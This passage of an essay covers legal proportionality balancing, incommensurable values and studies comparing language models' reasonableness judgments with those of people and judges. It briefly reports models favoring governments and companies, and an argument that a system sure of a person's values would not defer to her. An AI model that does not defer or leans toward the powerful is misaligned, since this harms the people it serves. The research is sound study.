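The number of grades can also change the result. Alexy describes a nine-grade scale too, which divides each of the three grades into three and doubles the number at every step, from 1 to 256. He regards calling a paraplegic man a "cripple" as a very serious violation, the top grade, because it attacks the man's dignity. If the award of damages was only a moderately serious interference, one grade down, the result is 128/256 = ½, so the officer's right outweighs the magazine's and a court would be wrong to refuse him damages. On the three-grade scale, the court could have refused, because both interferences count simply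 as serious and the result is a stalemate. A stalemate may therefore mean only that the scale is too coarse to show a difference.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a judgment the grades that the judges must have assigned. In its decision on cannabis, the German court upheld the criminal ban although it described the legislature's factual assumptions as only "maintainable", which makes *R*ⱼ ½. The highest possible value of *I*ⱼ is 4. If the abstract weights were equal and the result did not exceed 1, *I*ᵢ cannot have been more than 2, so the court must have considered the ban a moderate interference with liberty at most. Anyone who thinks that a criminal prohibition is a serious interference can therefore identify this grade as the point on which they disagree with the court. This seems to me the formula's most practical use, because courts often leave some of these grades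 unstated.

### Lines, rocks, apples and oranges

Many critics argue that no one can balance such interests rationally because the interests are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court raised the same objection in *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988), a case about interstate commerce rather than individual rights. He compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

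The U.S. Supreme Court is still divided over the comparison. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a case about a California law on pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated Scalia's image and asked how judges could weigh economic costs to some people against noneconomic benefits to others. According to SCOTUSblog, Justices Thomas and Barrett agreed with him on this point and the other six justices did not.

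Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, replies that Scalia chose a misleading image. Nothing converts length into weight, but people compare apples with oranges all the time, by the pound or by price. Borowski takes the example from the American legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff, who accepted that one constitutional interest can sometimes clearly outweigh another, though he is often cited as an opponent of balancing. Aleinikoff worried about where the scale comes from, since it has to be something other than the judges' personal preferences.

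Alexy proposes importance for the constitution as the common measure. In the *Titanic* case, a judge would compare how much the insult and the award of 12,000 Deutschmarks each matter from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the insult directly with the money. Everyone arguing about what the constitution requires shares that point of view. Alexy thinks that this, together with a scale of grades, is enough to make the interests commensurable.

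His reply succeeds against the claim that comparison is impossible. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar butt would plainly be excessive, although liberty and clean streets have no natural unit in common. The reply is less successful against Aleinikoff's worry. Apples have a price because many people buy and sell them, but no market sets the constitutional importance of an insult, and two judges can reason in good faith from the constitution and grade the insult differently. Philosophers disagree more broadly about whether such values can be compared at all.

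The German critic Jürgen Habermas similarly wrote that judges weigh interests "arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies", because no rational standards exist for doing it. Bernhard Schlink, another German critic, thought that balancing is ultimately subjective. Alexy answers that the judges in the tobacco and *Titanic* cases gave reasons that others can understand and criticize, such as the context of the joke about birth names. The judges followed precedent, but they also argued about whether the result was correct.

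Alexy claims only that balancing yields one rational answer in some cases, and that there are enough of them to make the method worthwhile. Borowski calls this the moderate thesis and believes that most people in the field accept it. Borowski adds that critics often attack a stronger claim that nobody holds, that balancing yields one rational answer in every case. I find the moderate thesis hard to deny, given the cigar butt example, but it doesn't tell us how many of the disputes that reach a constitutional court have a clear answer.

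Some scholars think courts should balance only once, at a general level, and then apply the result as a rule. A court might decide in advance which kinds of insult justify damages and never weigh the two interests again. Borowski objects that such a rule, like the five-minute limit for clearing spills, gives the wrong result in some unusual cases.

### How much can the numbers do?

A more technical objection is that the formula multiplies and divides values from an ordinal scale. "Light", "moderate" and "serious" are ranked in order, but the scale doesn't measure the distances between them, and multiplication and division need a scale that does. Borowski quotes this objection from Niels Petersen (*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, 2013), who argues that an arbitrary choice of numbers can determine the result.

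Whether it does depends on how much of the formula is in use. If the judges compare only the two intensities, any rising series of numbers gives the same winner, because a serious interference always gets a higher number than a moderate one. The trouble starts when they multiply. Suppose the interference with principle *i* is serious but its abstract weight is light, while both grades for principle *j* are moderate, and the facts are reliable on both sides. The winner then depends on the number that stands for "serious":

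- With 1, 2 and 4, the result is (4 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 1, a stalemate.
- With 1, 2 and 3, it is 3/4, and principle *j* prevails.
- With 1, 2 and 5, it is 5/4, and principle *i* prevails.

All three series preserve the order of the grades. Alexy prefers a steep series because he thinks a right should become disproportionately harder to override as the interference grows more severe. On his nine-grade scale, the weight of liberty in the cigar-butt case is 256/1, compared with only 8 if he had numbered the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracted. But his reason supports steep series in general, so it doesn't favor doubling the number at each step over tripling it.

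Borowski replies that the numbers only illustrate a result judges reach in some other way, and that three rough grades are almost as easy to justify as a plain ranking. Alexy agrees that nobody could place constitutional harms on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. He thinks even nine grades are near the limit, because nobody could understand, let alone defend, the claim that an interference was "seriously slightly moderate". These replies support the simple comparison of intensities, but not the full formula in a case like the one above, where the outcome depends on the numbers chosen. A judge in such a case has to decide directly whether the severity of the interference makes up for the principle's low abstract weight.

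Alexy's broader answer to the charge of false precision is that the formula organizes an argument but does not replace it. Each number stands for a proposition, such as "the interference with freedom of expression is serious", which someone has to defend with legal and moral reasons. He compares this with ordinary legal deduction, which lawyers call subsumption. For example, German law punishes murder with life imprisonment, treacherous killing is murder, and killing a defenseless sleeper is treacherous, so the penalty for killing a defenseless sleeper is life imprisonment. The deduction is valid, but it cannot establish that killing a sleeper is treacherous. Lawyers still find it useful to set out the steps because this shows which premises need support.

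Thomas Riehm, a German law professor, argued that the construction of the scale was opaque, that the method turned balancing into mathematics, and that it broke the rules of commutativity and linearity. Commutativity means that the order of the factors does not affect the product, and linearity means, roughly, that equal changes in an input produce equal changes in the output. *Formale Überlegungen zu Thomas Riehms Kritik an der Gewichtsformel* (2014), a formal analysis of his criticism, checked how Alexy builds and uses the scale and did not confirm these findings. This defends the formula against the charge of mathematical error but does not give a reason for using 1, 2 and 4.

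Riehm's own account of balancing needs hardly any arithmetic. *Die „Würdigung aller Umstände des Einzelfalls“* discusses the many German judgments that tell trial courts to consider all the circumstances of the case. Under one provision of the civil code, for instance, a debtor may refuse to perform a contract if the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the creditor's interest. Legal rules determine which circumstances count, and they exclude the debtor's sex and religion, for example. Rules can also fix some relative weights, for instance by making one factor normally matter more than another. An appeal court can check whether the trial judge followed these rules. But no objective measure settles how much a factor weighs in the particular case or which side prevails, and Riehm thinks the judge's personal conviction has to decide both.

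Sometimes the judge has no firm view on which side should win. Riehm writes that every practicing lawyer knows what it is like to lean one way today and the other way tomorrow. He proposes that the law should specify in advance who loses in that situation, just as the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under Alexy's similar stalemate rule for constitutional cases, a tie leaves the legislature's decision in place.

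### What the German court actually does

Alexy presents his theory partly as a description of how the Federal Constitutional Court reasons, but the description is only partly accurate. It fits disputes between private parties, such as the *Titanic* case, and cases in which the court upholds a statute or regulation, such as those on tobacco warnings and cannabis. When the court strikes down a statute at the balancing step, it usually relies on narrower grounds.

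One of these grounds is that the law makes the wrong person pay. The state of Hesse required publishers to give its libraries a free copy of every book, including expensive art books with small print runs. The court accepted the aim but held that the state had to compensate publishers when the cost was so high. In effect, it also made an exception for a group that the law burdened unusually heavily, which is another common ground.

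Inconsistency is a third. German courts once had to publish their declarations that someone was legally incapable, but only if the cause was alcoholism or squandering money. The official reason was to protect people who might do business with that person. But those two causes accounted for about 10% of cases, and the need for protection was just as great in the rest, which suggested that the real purpose was to stigmatize. In other cases a law requires more than is necessary to achieve its aim. A statute on the care of horses' hooves required specialist hoof technicians to qualify in everything a farrier does. The court thought theoretical knowledge of the other techniques would be enough, since a technician could send a difficult horse to a farrier.

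More than 85% of the decisions in which the court struck down a statute at the balancing step fall into one or more of these four groups. In most of them, the judges did not have to say that one constitutional value outweighed another. The court does say so occasionally, mainly in criminal law, but even then it tends to make limited changes to the statute and leave its main purpose intact. The objections to Alexy's formula therefore have less force against the court's practice. This practice also suggests that judges are most reluctant to rely on a comparison of values alone when overruling an elected legislature.

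### What someone must judge first

Anyone using the formula must first decide which interests to include, and that choice can change the result considerably. Engel gave GPT-3.5, an older language model, the case of a patient in chronic pain who wanted to grow more cannabis than the law allowed. The patient won in 85 of 100 runs when the prompt listed one opposing public aim, but in only 45 when it listed four.

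The judge must then grade the interference with the right and the harm that would follow without the measure. Grading the harm requires predicting it as well as evaluating it. To set the abstract weights, the judge needs a view about which principles matter more in general. The reliability grades depend on evidence, but giving plausible evidence half the weight of reliable evidence is a further choice. Under that choice, a serious harm supported by plausible evidence counts the same as a moderate harm supported by reliable evidence.

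Once these values are assigned, the formula multiplies the three numbers on each side and compares the two products. When the abstract weights and the reliability of the facts are the same on both sides, as in the *Titanic* case, the comparison depends only on which of two grades is higher, which the judge already knows from assigning them.

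## Can the values in these tradeoffs be compared at all?

A shop with $20,000 a year to spend on preventing falls could install cameras over every aisle, with software that detects spills within seconds, or it could pay an employee to patrol the aisles. The cameras would prevent more falls than the patrols, but they would film every customer. A careful manager might think for a long time and find neither option better. Some people would say that safety and privacy cannot be compared, but this can mean several things. Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for what Ruth Chang calls a "jumble of loosely related ideas" in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013).

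### No common unit, no comparison, and parity

Incommensurable values have no common unit, but people can often rank options without one. For example, filming customers in the changing rooms to prevent one fall in ten years would plainly be worse than accepting the risk. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) concludes that incommensurability cannot be what makes a choice hard, because one of two incommensurable options may clearly be better.

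Calling two options incomparable is a much stronger claim. It means that no ranking of any kind holds between them in a particular respect. Cameras are better than patrols at detecting spills and worse for privacy, so anyone who calls the two incomparable must mean that they are incomparable as ways of taking reasonable care overall.

Chang herself thinks options in a hard choice are often on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If the difference in value between two options favors one of them, that one is better, and if the difference is zero, they are equal. She thinks the difference can also be nonzero without favoring either option. This happens when the options are very different in kind but similar in overall value, like an original but poorly developed essay and a solid but derivative one that both deserve a B.

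### The small-improvement argument

It may seem simpler to say that the cameras and the patrols are equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out:

1. As a way of taking reasonable care, the cameras are neither better nor worse than the patrols.
2. The supplier now cuts the price of the cameras by $100 a year. The discounted cameras are better than the full-price ones.
3. The discounted cameras are still not better than the patrols.
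4. If the full-price cameras and the patrols were equally good, anything better than those cameras would also be better than the patrols. The discounted cameras are a counterexample, so the two options are not equally good.
5. The full-price cameras are therefore neither better than the patrols, nor worse, nor equally good.

A small improvement to either option breaks an exact tie. If two mops are identical, a one-dollar discount on one settles which to buy, but $100 off the cameras does little to help a manager who is worried about filming customers.

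The argument depends on the judgments in steps 1 and 3, which could be mistaken. Chang defends such judgments with an example about taste. Someone who likes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, and may still find neither tastier after adding whipped cream to the pie. That person is the authority on what tastes better to them, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a judge has no such authority over what reasonable care requires. Chang replies that people need only enough confidence to act on, such as being sure enough that the kitchen lights are off not to go back and check. She accepts that higher stakes require more confidence, so the argument is less secure for legal judgments than for judgments of taste.

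### Rival explanations

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the argument in 1986 to show that some options are incomparable, such as careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist. He thinks that because there are good reasons for each, a person may reasonably choose whichever they want. Chang objects that if wanting something is relevant, it should already have counted in the comparison, and if it isn't, it cannot justify the choice. Her objection is even harder to answer when the person choosing is a judge, whose personal wants should not count.

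Chang uses a "chaining" argument to show that such options are comparable after all. If the cameras were made slightly less reliable, again and again, they would eventually miss nearly every spill. They would then be clearly worse than the patrols, and so comparable with them. If one small loss of reliability cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones, the original cameras must be comparable with the patrols too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this may be a sorites, the kind of argument that "proves" a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes.

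The philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that the cameras are better. His best-known argument concludes that there is no range of camera prices at which neither option is better. If there were such a range, its lower edge would surely be blurred. At prices just below it, the patrols would definitely not be better, but it would be unclear whether the cameras were. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds, roughly, that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better. By this principle the cameras would be better at those prices, so the edge would not be blurred. Broome finds a blurred edge undeniable, so he rejects the range.

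Critics have given many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* concludes that they weaken Broome's argument. But the vagueness view does not depend on that argument. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, argues that the argument named in the title does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness. A small discount could leave a borderline case borderline. Chang answers that if hard choices were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle them arbitrarily, which does not fit how people treat a choice of career.

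Other philosophers think that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but that we do not know which. On this view, more information or clearer thinking might resolve the manager's difficulty, though perhaps no human could ever have enough of either.

### What a judge could do

Suppose a shop uses patrols instead of cameras, and a customer who slips there sues, arguing that cameras would have caught the spill. If the two options are on a par, the judge can reject this argument without ranking them, because the shop did not choose the worse option. If they are incomparable, whether the shop's choice was justified depends on the standard used. Some theorists require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, and by that standard neither patrols nor cameras could have been justified. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that no alternative be better, and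 by his standard the shop did nothing wrong.

If "better" is vague, there may be no fact about whether the shop fell short, so the judge must draw a line or rely on a default. If the judge merely doesn't know, there is a right answer to look for, and the burden of proof can determine who loses when nobody finds it. The customer normally has that burden, so the shop would probably win on most of these views. The disagreement matters more in practice when judges must make the choice themselves, as when deciding which of two good parents a child will live with.

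Treating either option as acceptable also carries a risk. A shop with the discounted cameras could switch to patrols because the cameras are not better. Later it could switch to full-price cameras because the patrols are not better than those. Each step would be defensible, but the shop would end up paying $100 more for the cameras it started with. Broome sees nothing irrational in this if the person disowns the earlier choice, but thinks endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Precedent gives courts some protection, since a court that has approved the first switch must follow, distinguish or overrule that decision before approving the second.

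### What an optimizer does with a hard choice

Many AI systems choose by adding up weighted scores. Suppose an engineer gives the cameras 9 out of 10 for safety and 3 for privacy, and the patrols 5 for safety and 8 for privacy. If safety has 60% of the weight, the cameras score 6.6 and the patrols 6.2. If it has 50%, the patrols score 6.5 and the cameras 6. At a weight of exactly five-ninths the two tie, but a discount on the cameras worth a tenth of a point would put them ahead. A weighted sum always produces a winner or an exact tie, so it can't represent the case in the small-improvement argument, where neither option is better and slightly improving one doesn't make it better than the other.

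Coarser scores do not solve this problem. On a scale as coarse as Alexy's three grades, if cameras and patrols tied, they would still tie after a $100 discount on the cameras. But the discounted cameras would also tie with the same cameras at full price, which are plainly worse.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimizers cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference, and calls this the Identification Problem. A single overall score assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. Wang calls pairs of options that violate it "incommensurable", whether or not they are on a par in Chang's sense.

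Engineers can avoid a single score by computing a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no alternative beats on one objective without losing on another. In a study that Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and compared them on outcomes including total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance. Some policies were worse than an alternative on every outcome that mattered, so anyone could reject them. The researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

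A Pareto frontier excludes options that involve needless losses, much as the necessity step does in a proportionality test, but it does not distinguish hard choices from easy ones. The cameras and the patrols are both on the frontier, and cameras in the changing rooms would be too if they made the shop even slightly safer. Wang gives the more extreme example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A Pareto method keeps both options because each is better on one objective.

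In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Spizzirri argues that such methods only postpone putting the values on a common scale. When the system acts, it must choose one option from the frontier. It can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common scale. It can break the tie arbitrarily, which in Spizzirri's view abandons the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical when there are many decisions.

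Spizzirri is right that the frontier does not determine which option to choose, but a judge with two acceptable options also has to choose one. Choosing patrols does not imply that they are better, or that privacy can be exchanged for other goods at some rate. An arbitrary choice betrays people's values only if it might result in a worse option. If the system has first excluded every worse option, the remaining question is whether it may choose, and on what terms.

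### Could a system represent a hard choice?

Wang suggests getting around the Identification Problem by giving an AI agent several scoring models with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer one option to another only if every model scores it higher. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking of the options.

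Suppose any weight for safety from 50% to 60% is defensible in the shop's case. The patrols score higher at one end of the range and the cameras at the other, so the system would flag the choice as hard. A discount worth a tenth of a point would not change this, but an improvement worth six-tenths would, because the cameras would then score higher at every weight in the range. The changing-room cameras, if they scored 9.1 for safety but zero for privacy, would score lower than the patrols at every weight. Wang has not built such a system, but the arithmetic shows that the Identification Problem affects systems with a single fixed scale, not every system that calculates.

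Using a range of weights also answers part of an objection in Laitinen and Sahlgren's *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022). They point out that parity is not transitive. The full-price cameras may be on a par with the patrols, and the patrols with the discounted cameras, even though the discounted cameras are better than the full-price ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect this to be a heavy burden for machine learning, because the training data would have to describe pairs of options as well as individual ones. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs. But a range of weights produces the non-transitive pattern from each option's own scores, so nobody needs to label the pairs.

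Their wider warning that differences in value may not match measurable differences still applies. A tenth car adds much less to its owner's life than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless. Someone also has to choose the range of weights. With limits of 50% and 60%, an improvement of 0.49 points leaves the choice hard and one of 0.51 settles it, which is hardly more believable than a single exact weight. Disagreement among the models would also need explaining, since their weights could be equally permissible, different ways of making a vague word precise, or guesses at one correct weight that nobody knows. This is a weak objection to machines, though, because philosophers have the same difficulty explaining people's hard choices.

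Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces success to one number. Goodman argues that if some human values do not fit on such a scale, there are choices that AI cannot resolve, however intelligent it becomes. But a system trained to maximize one number need not rank options on a single scale. For example, a developer could train it to maximize how often it correctly labels one option as better than, worse than, equal to or on a par with another.

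Wang accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could collect the data. Few people can reliably distinguish parity from indifference or uncertainty, and a small group of experts with that ability would not represent the public. Existing data is also limited because developers training language models commonly show people two answers and ask which is better, with no option to say that neither is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyze what follows when someone with two conflicting values must choose anyway.

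In a model by Benavoli and colleagues, a person balances her values slightly differently each time, so she might choose cameras on Monday and patrols on Tuesday. A system that assumes she has one complete ranking will treat her as error-prone, even though she is fully rational. If it is also certain that it knows her values, it has no reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable, and having the system learn several utility functions instead of one. Their result is mathematical and concerns an idealized person, but it shows how a training method can make rational choices look like mistakes.

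Language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but Wang does not count this as facing a hard choice, since a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is predicting text and has no stake in the holiday. Measures of a model's uncertainty do not identify hard choices either, because an even split between two answers could reflect missing information or an exact tie. For an adviser, though, having a stake seems less important than flagging hard choices correctly. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that leading models systematically failed to distinguish preference problems that had a determinate answer from those that did not, even when they only had to check a proposed solution. The problems without a determinate answer involved incomplete information or had no valid solution, so the study shows a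 related weakness but does not test for parity.

### A missing capacity or a missing authority?

Even a system that identified hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, not just selecting one. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If he decided to fight after long reflection, he would also have decided what kind of person to be. Chang calls this commitment, in which people give themselves a new reason by putting their will behind one option. She thinks it is also rational to drift into an option without committing to it. Wang argues that no known AI can revise its own goals through commitment, because even systems that modify themselves do so within a framework that people designed.

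Goodman applies Chang's idea to a hiring algorithm that is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proved that several attractive definitions of statistical fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one. But definitions can conflict without being on a par, since one may be better for a particular job. Goodman could still be right that people should make the choice, because the algorithm will affect applicants who never agreed to let it decide what fairness means.

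Laitinen and Sahlgren treat authority as the central issue. People have "normative powers", such as the power to create a duty by making a promise, and robots do not. Designers may not have the relevant power either, just as someone who is not chairing a meeting cannot make the chair's rulings. A designer could program a robot to always prefer patrols, but that would only hide the hard choice from the robot.

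Sartre's student was choosing his own life, so his capacity to commit himself mattered a great deal. A judge chooses for other people, and the judgment binds them because of the judge's office, even if the judge found the case easy. A passer-by who reflected deeply and committed herself to patrols would not bind the shop. The law also gives effect to procedures that have no will, as when courts select jurors by lot. So in legal decisions, machines seem to lack mainly authority. That would not justify giving them authority, since a judge must also give reasons and answer to an appeal court, and a random selection offers no reasons to review.

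A machine could imitate one useful feature of commitment by recording its choice of patrols and keeping to it. This would stop the shop from drifting back to full-price cameras. But Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a fixed commitment leads to new hard choices. If the supplier later offers cameras that blur customers' faces, somebody with authority over the shop must decide whether the commitment still holds.

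## Do AI models judge reasonableness as people do?

An AI system that imitates careful people has to predict what they would consider reasonable. Language models might do this well, because their training text includes many arguments about whether somebody drove too fast or waited too long. But that text also includes statutes, judgments and textbooks, which often describe reasonable care differently from the way jurors seem to judge it. Researchers have tested what the models learned by giving them surveys and cases that people have also answered.

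### Putting a number on "reasonable"

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home for repairs, or how many weeks late a building project may be. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's 2018 study. About half of the 500 human participants said what quantity would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal. The researchers then put each question 20 times to each of 26 models that six companies had released in 2024 and 2025, asking for the reasonable quantity.

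The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on two questions, one about late building projects and one about how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone should report them. On the other 23 questions, the distributions of answers differed, though many of the differences were modest. But on several questions that affect a government or a company, the models' typical answer was more favorable to it than the typical human answer.

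| Reasonable quantity | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop takes | 12 | 15 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
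| Months an employer may stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

The models' median length for immigrant detention is nine times the human one, which makes it hard to accept Patel and colleagues' claim that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human answer. They also did not design their questions to detect a bias toward governments or companies, so that pattern needs a separate test.

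Some of the models' answers may repeat legal rules from their training data. US federal law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, which matches the models' median. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice for a landlord, and a California statute presumes that 24 hours is reasonable. The instructions asked everyone to imagine a legal setting and not to consult outside sources, but a model could follow them and still reproduce a statute from its training data. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data contained the answers. They may be right about car safety, since no statute sets the share of profits that a car maker should spend on it.

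The models also agreed with each other more than people did. Patel and colleagues measured this with the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between an answer and the middle answer. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a city park, the deviation was $75 among people and zero among models, because at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. For unexpected extra costs on a $10,000 building contract, it was $500 among people and zero among models.

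Patel and colleagues think the models were treating a standard like a rule, but this goes a little beyond the evidence. The question about landlords mentioned no circumstances that might justify a different answer, so it does not show whether the models would also demand 24 hours' notice from a landlord with a burst pipe. The models were also not always more uniform than people. Their typical distance from the middle answer was 60 days for immigrant detention, compared with 8 among people. For the gap between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage, it was 2,000 miles, compared with 100 among people.

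The statistical tests probably overstate how certain these differences are. They treat the models' answers to each question, usually about 500, as independent, but each model supplied up to 20 of them, and 20 answers from one model are not as independent as answers from 20 people. The tests do not affect the gaps between the medians or the finding that models from six companies often chose the same number.

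Patel and colleagues also compared the models' answers to all 25 questions with those of different groups of people. The models were closer to men than to women, to white participants than to others, to people aged 45 or over than to younger people, and to graduates than to people without a bachelor's degree. The gaps were small. The largest was by education, where the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with non-graduates on a measure where 1 means the same pattern of answers. The groups of people differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions.

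The models had to give a number without reasoning. The people received no such instruction but spent less than seven minutes on average on the whole survey, so they cannot have thought for long. The study therefore compares first impressions. If a model reasoned before answering, its answers might move closer to people's, or it might draw on more statutes and move further away.

### Do the same facts matter?

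A model could give the same number as the average person and still respond differently than people do when the circumstances change. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested this by repeating three published studies with up to eight models, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision took place in a new session, with no memory of the others, because a model that sees two versions of a case may adjust its answers to fit what the researcher seems to expect. Arbel ran each study twice, once with the models' default settings and once with instructions to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democratic.

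Arbel gave seven models one of the studies, Jaeger's 2021 experiment on custom and cost, which included the chemical trucks case. Among Jaeger's participants, raising the share of others who took the precaution from 10% to 90% raised the negligence rating by 4.98 points on a 21-point scale. Among models playing a person, the same change raised the rating by 9.71 points. When the precaution was worth its cost, people's ratings were 1.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant, while the models' ratings were 4.41 points higher.

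So custom influenced both people and models more than cost did. Arbel stresses this result because legal textbooks treat custom only as evidence of reasonable care and give more prominence to cost. Custom had about 4.5 times as much effect as cost on people, but only 2.2 times as much on models. Under the default settings, custom's effect on the models fell to 8.50 points and cost's rose to 6.75, which brought the models closer to an economist's view. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a company was careless will normally be using the default settings.

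Mistral Medium's results were closest to people's, with effects of 7.42 points for custom and 1.69 for cost. Custom had the larger effect in every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Arbel offers two explanations for the models' sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or people may care about cost too and Jaeger's experiment was too small to show it. Jaeger later found that people do respond to cost when they know nothing about custom. This gives some support to the second explanation but does not settle the question, because Arbel's models did have information about custom. Repeating the original experiment with many more people would help decide between the two explanations.

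Another study, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, concerned consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the item, saying it is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated the customer's consent higher in that version, at 4.72 out of 7 compared with 3.68. A lawyer would find this odd, since a lie that matters more should do more to undermine consent.

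Seven of the eight models showed the same odd pattern for consent, but their ratings were much lower, averaging 2.42 when the lie was about the points and 2.08 when it was about the item. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models less likely to say that a deceived person had consented, but the experiment could not test this.

The remaining study was about a consumer who was told there would be no fee and then found a $2.99 charge in the fine print. Ordinary people thought a court would probably enforce the charge, were less sure that the consumer had consented to it, and thought it unfair. All eight models put the three ratings in the same order, but so did respondents from elite law schools, so the order does not show whether a model judges more like a consumer or a lawyer. The size of the ratings is more informative. When the models answered as particular people, five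 gave ratings closer to those of ordinary people and three gave ratings closer to those of the legally trained respondents, a split that could easily be due to chance.

No model matched people best in every area of law. Mistral Medium was closest on negligence and Grok-4-Fast on consent. On the hidden fee, Mistral Medium was one of the three models that resembled the lawyers. A court or company that chose a model because it matched people in one area would have to test it again for another.

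New sessions prevent a model from comparing its own answers but not from recalling the original studies, which were published before these models existed. Arbel accepts that some such recall is possible. Recall alone seems unlikely to explain the results, since a model repeating Jaeger's findings would presumably have reproduced the size of the effects too.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters, and the experiments support this. This weakness matters for tradeoffs because the outcome usually depends on how much weight each consideration deserves.

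### How models compare with professional judges

Judges differ from survey participants in training and experience, so a model might resemble one group but not the other. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Across versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

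Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a human judge, but none worked. Law students in the same experiment, however, had decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage and their argument that GPT must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. That argument assumes the professionals used their experience well. A judge who favors a sympathetic defendant may be softening a harsh rule or letting an irrelevant fact affect the decision, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The experiment was also small, with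 about eight judges for each version of the case, and it was about following precedent, not reasonableness.

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is closer to the subject because it compares a rule with a standard. It repeats an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann asked 61 federal judges whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska governed a car accident. Some judges had to apply a traditional rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened, and others a modern standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann report in their abstract, posted on the website Conflict of Laws, that the rule may have constrained judges more than the standard, but that even judges applying the rule were less predictable than expected.

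GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally expected result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture.

A perfect score means different things under a rule and under a standard. A judge who is told to apply the law of the place of the accident and applies the other state's law has made a mistake. But under the "most significant relationship" standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion it gives. Posner and Saran acknowledge this, although they count both as errors for consistency with the original study. GPT-5's record therefore shows that it applied the standard as uniformly as the rule, but not whether it applied the standard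 better than the judges did.

Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law. Published opinions give formal reasons for a decision and leave out the sympathies and pressures that may have influenced it. This explanation fits the results on precedent and choice of law better than Arbel's negligence results, where custom outweighed cost in most models despite what the textbooks teach. The difference may arise because people discuss careless driving all over the internet, while almost nobody except lawyers writes about which state's law governs an accident. If so, models will resemble ordinary people most on the standards they talk about.

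### Asking the same question in another way

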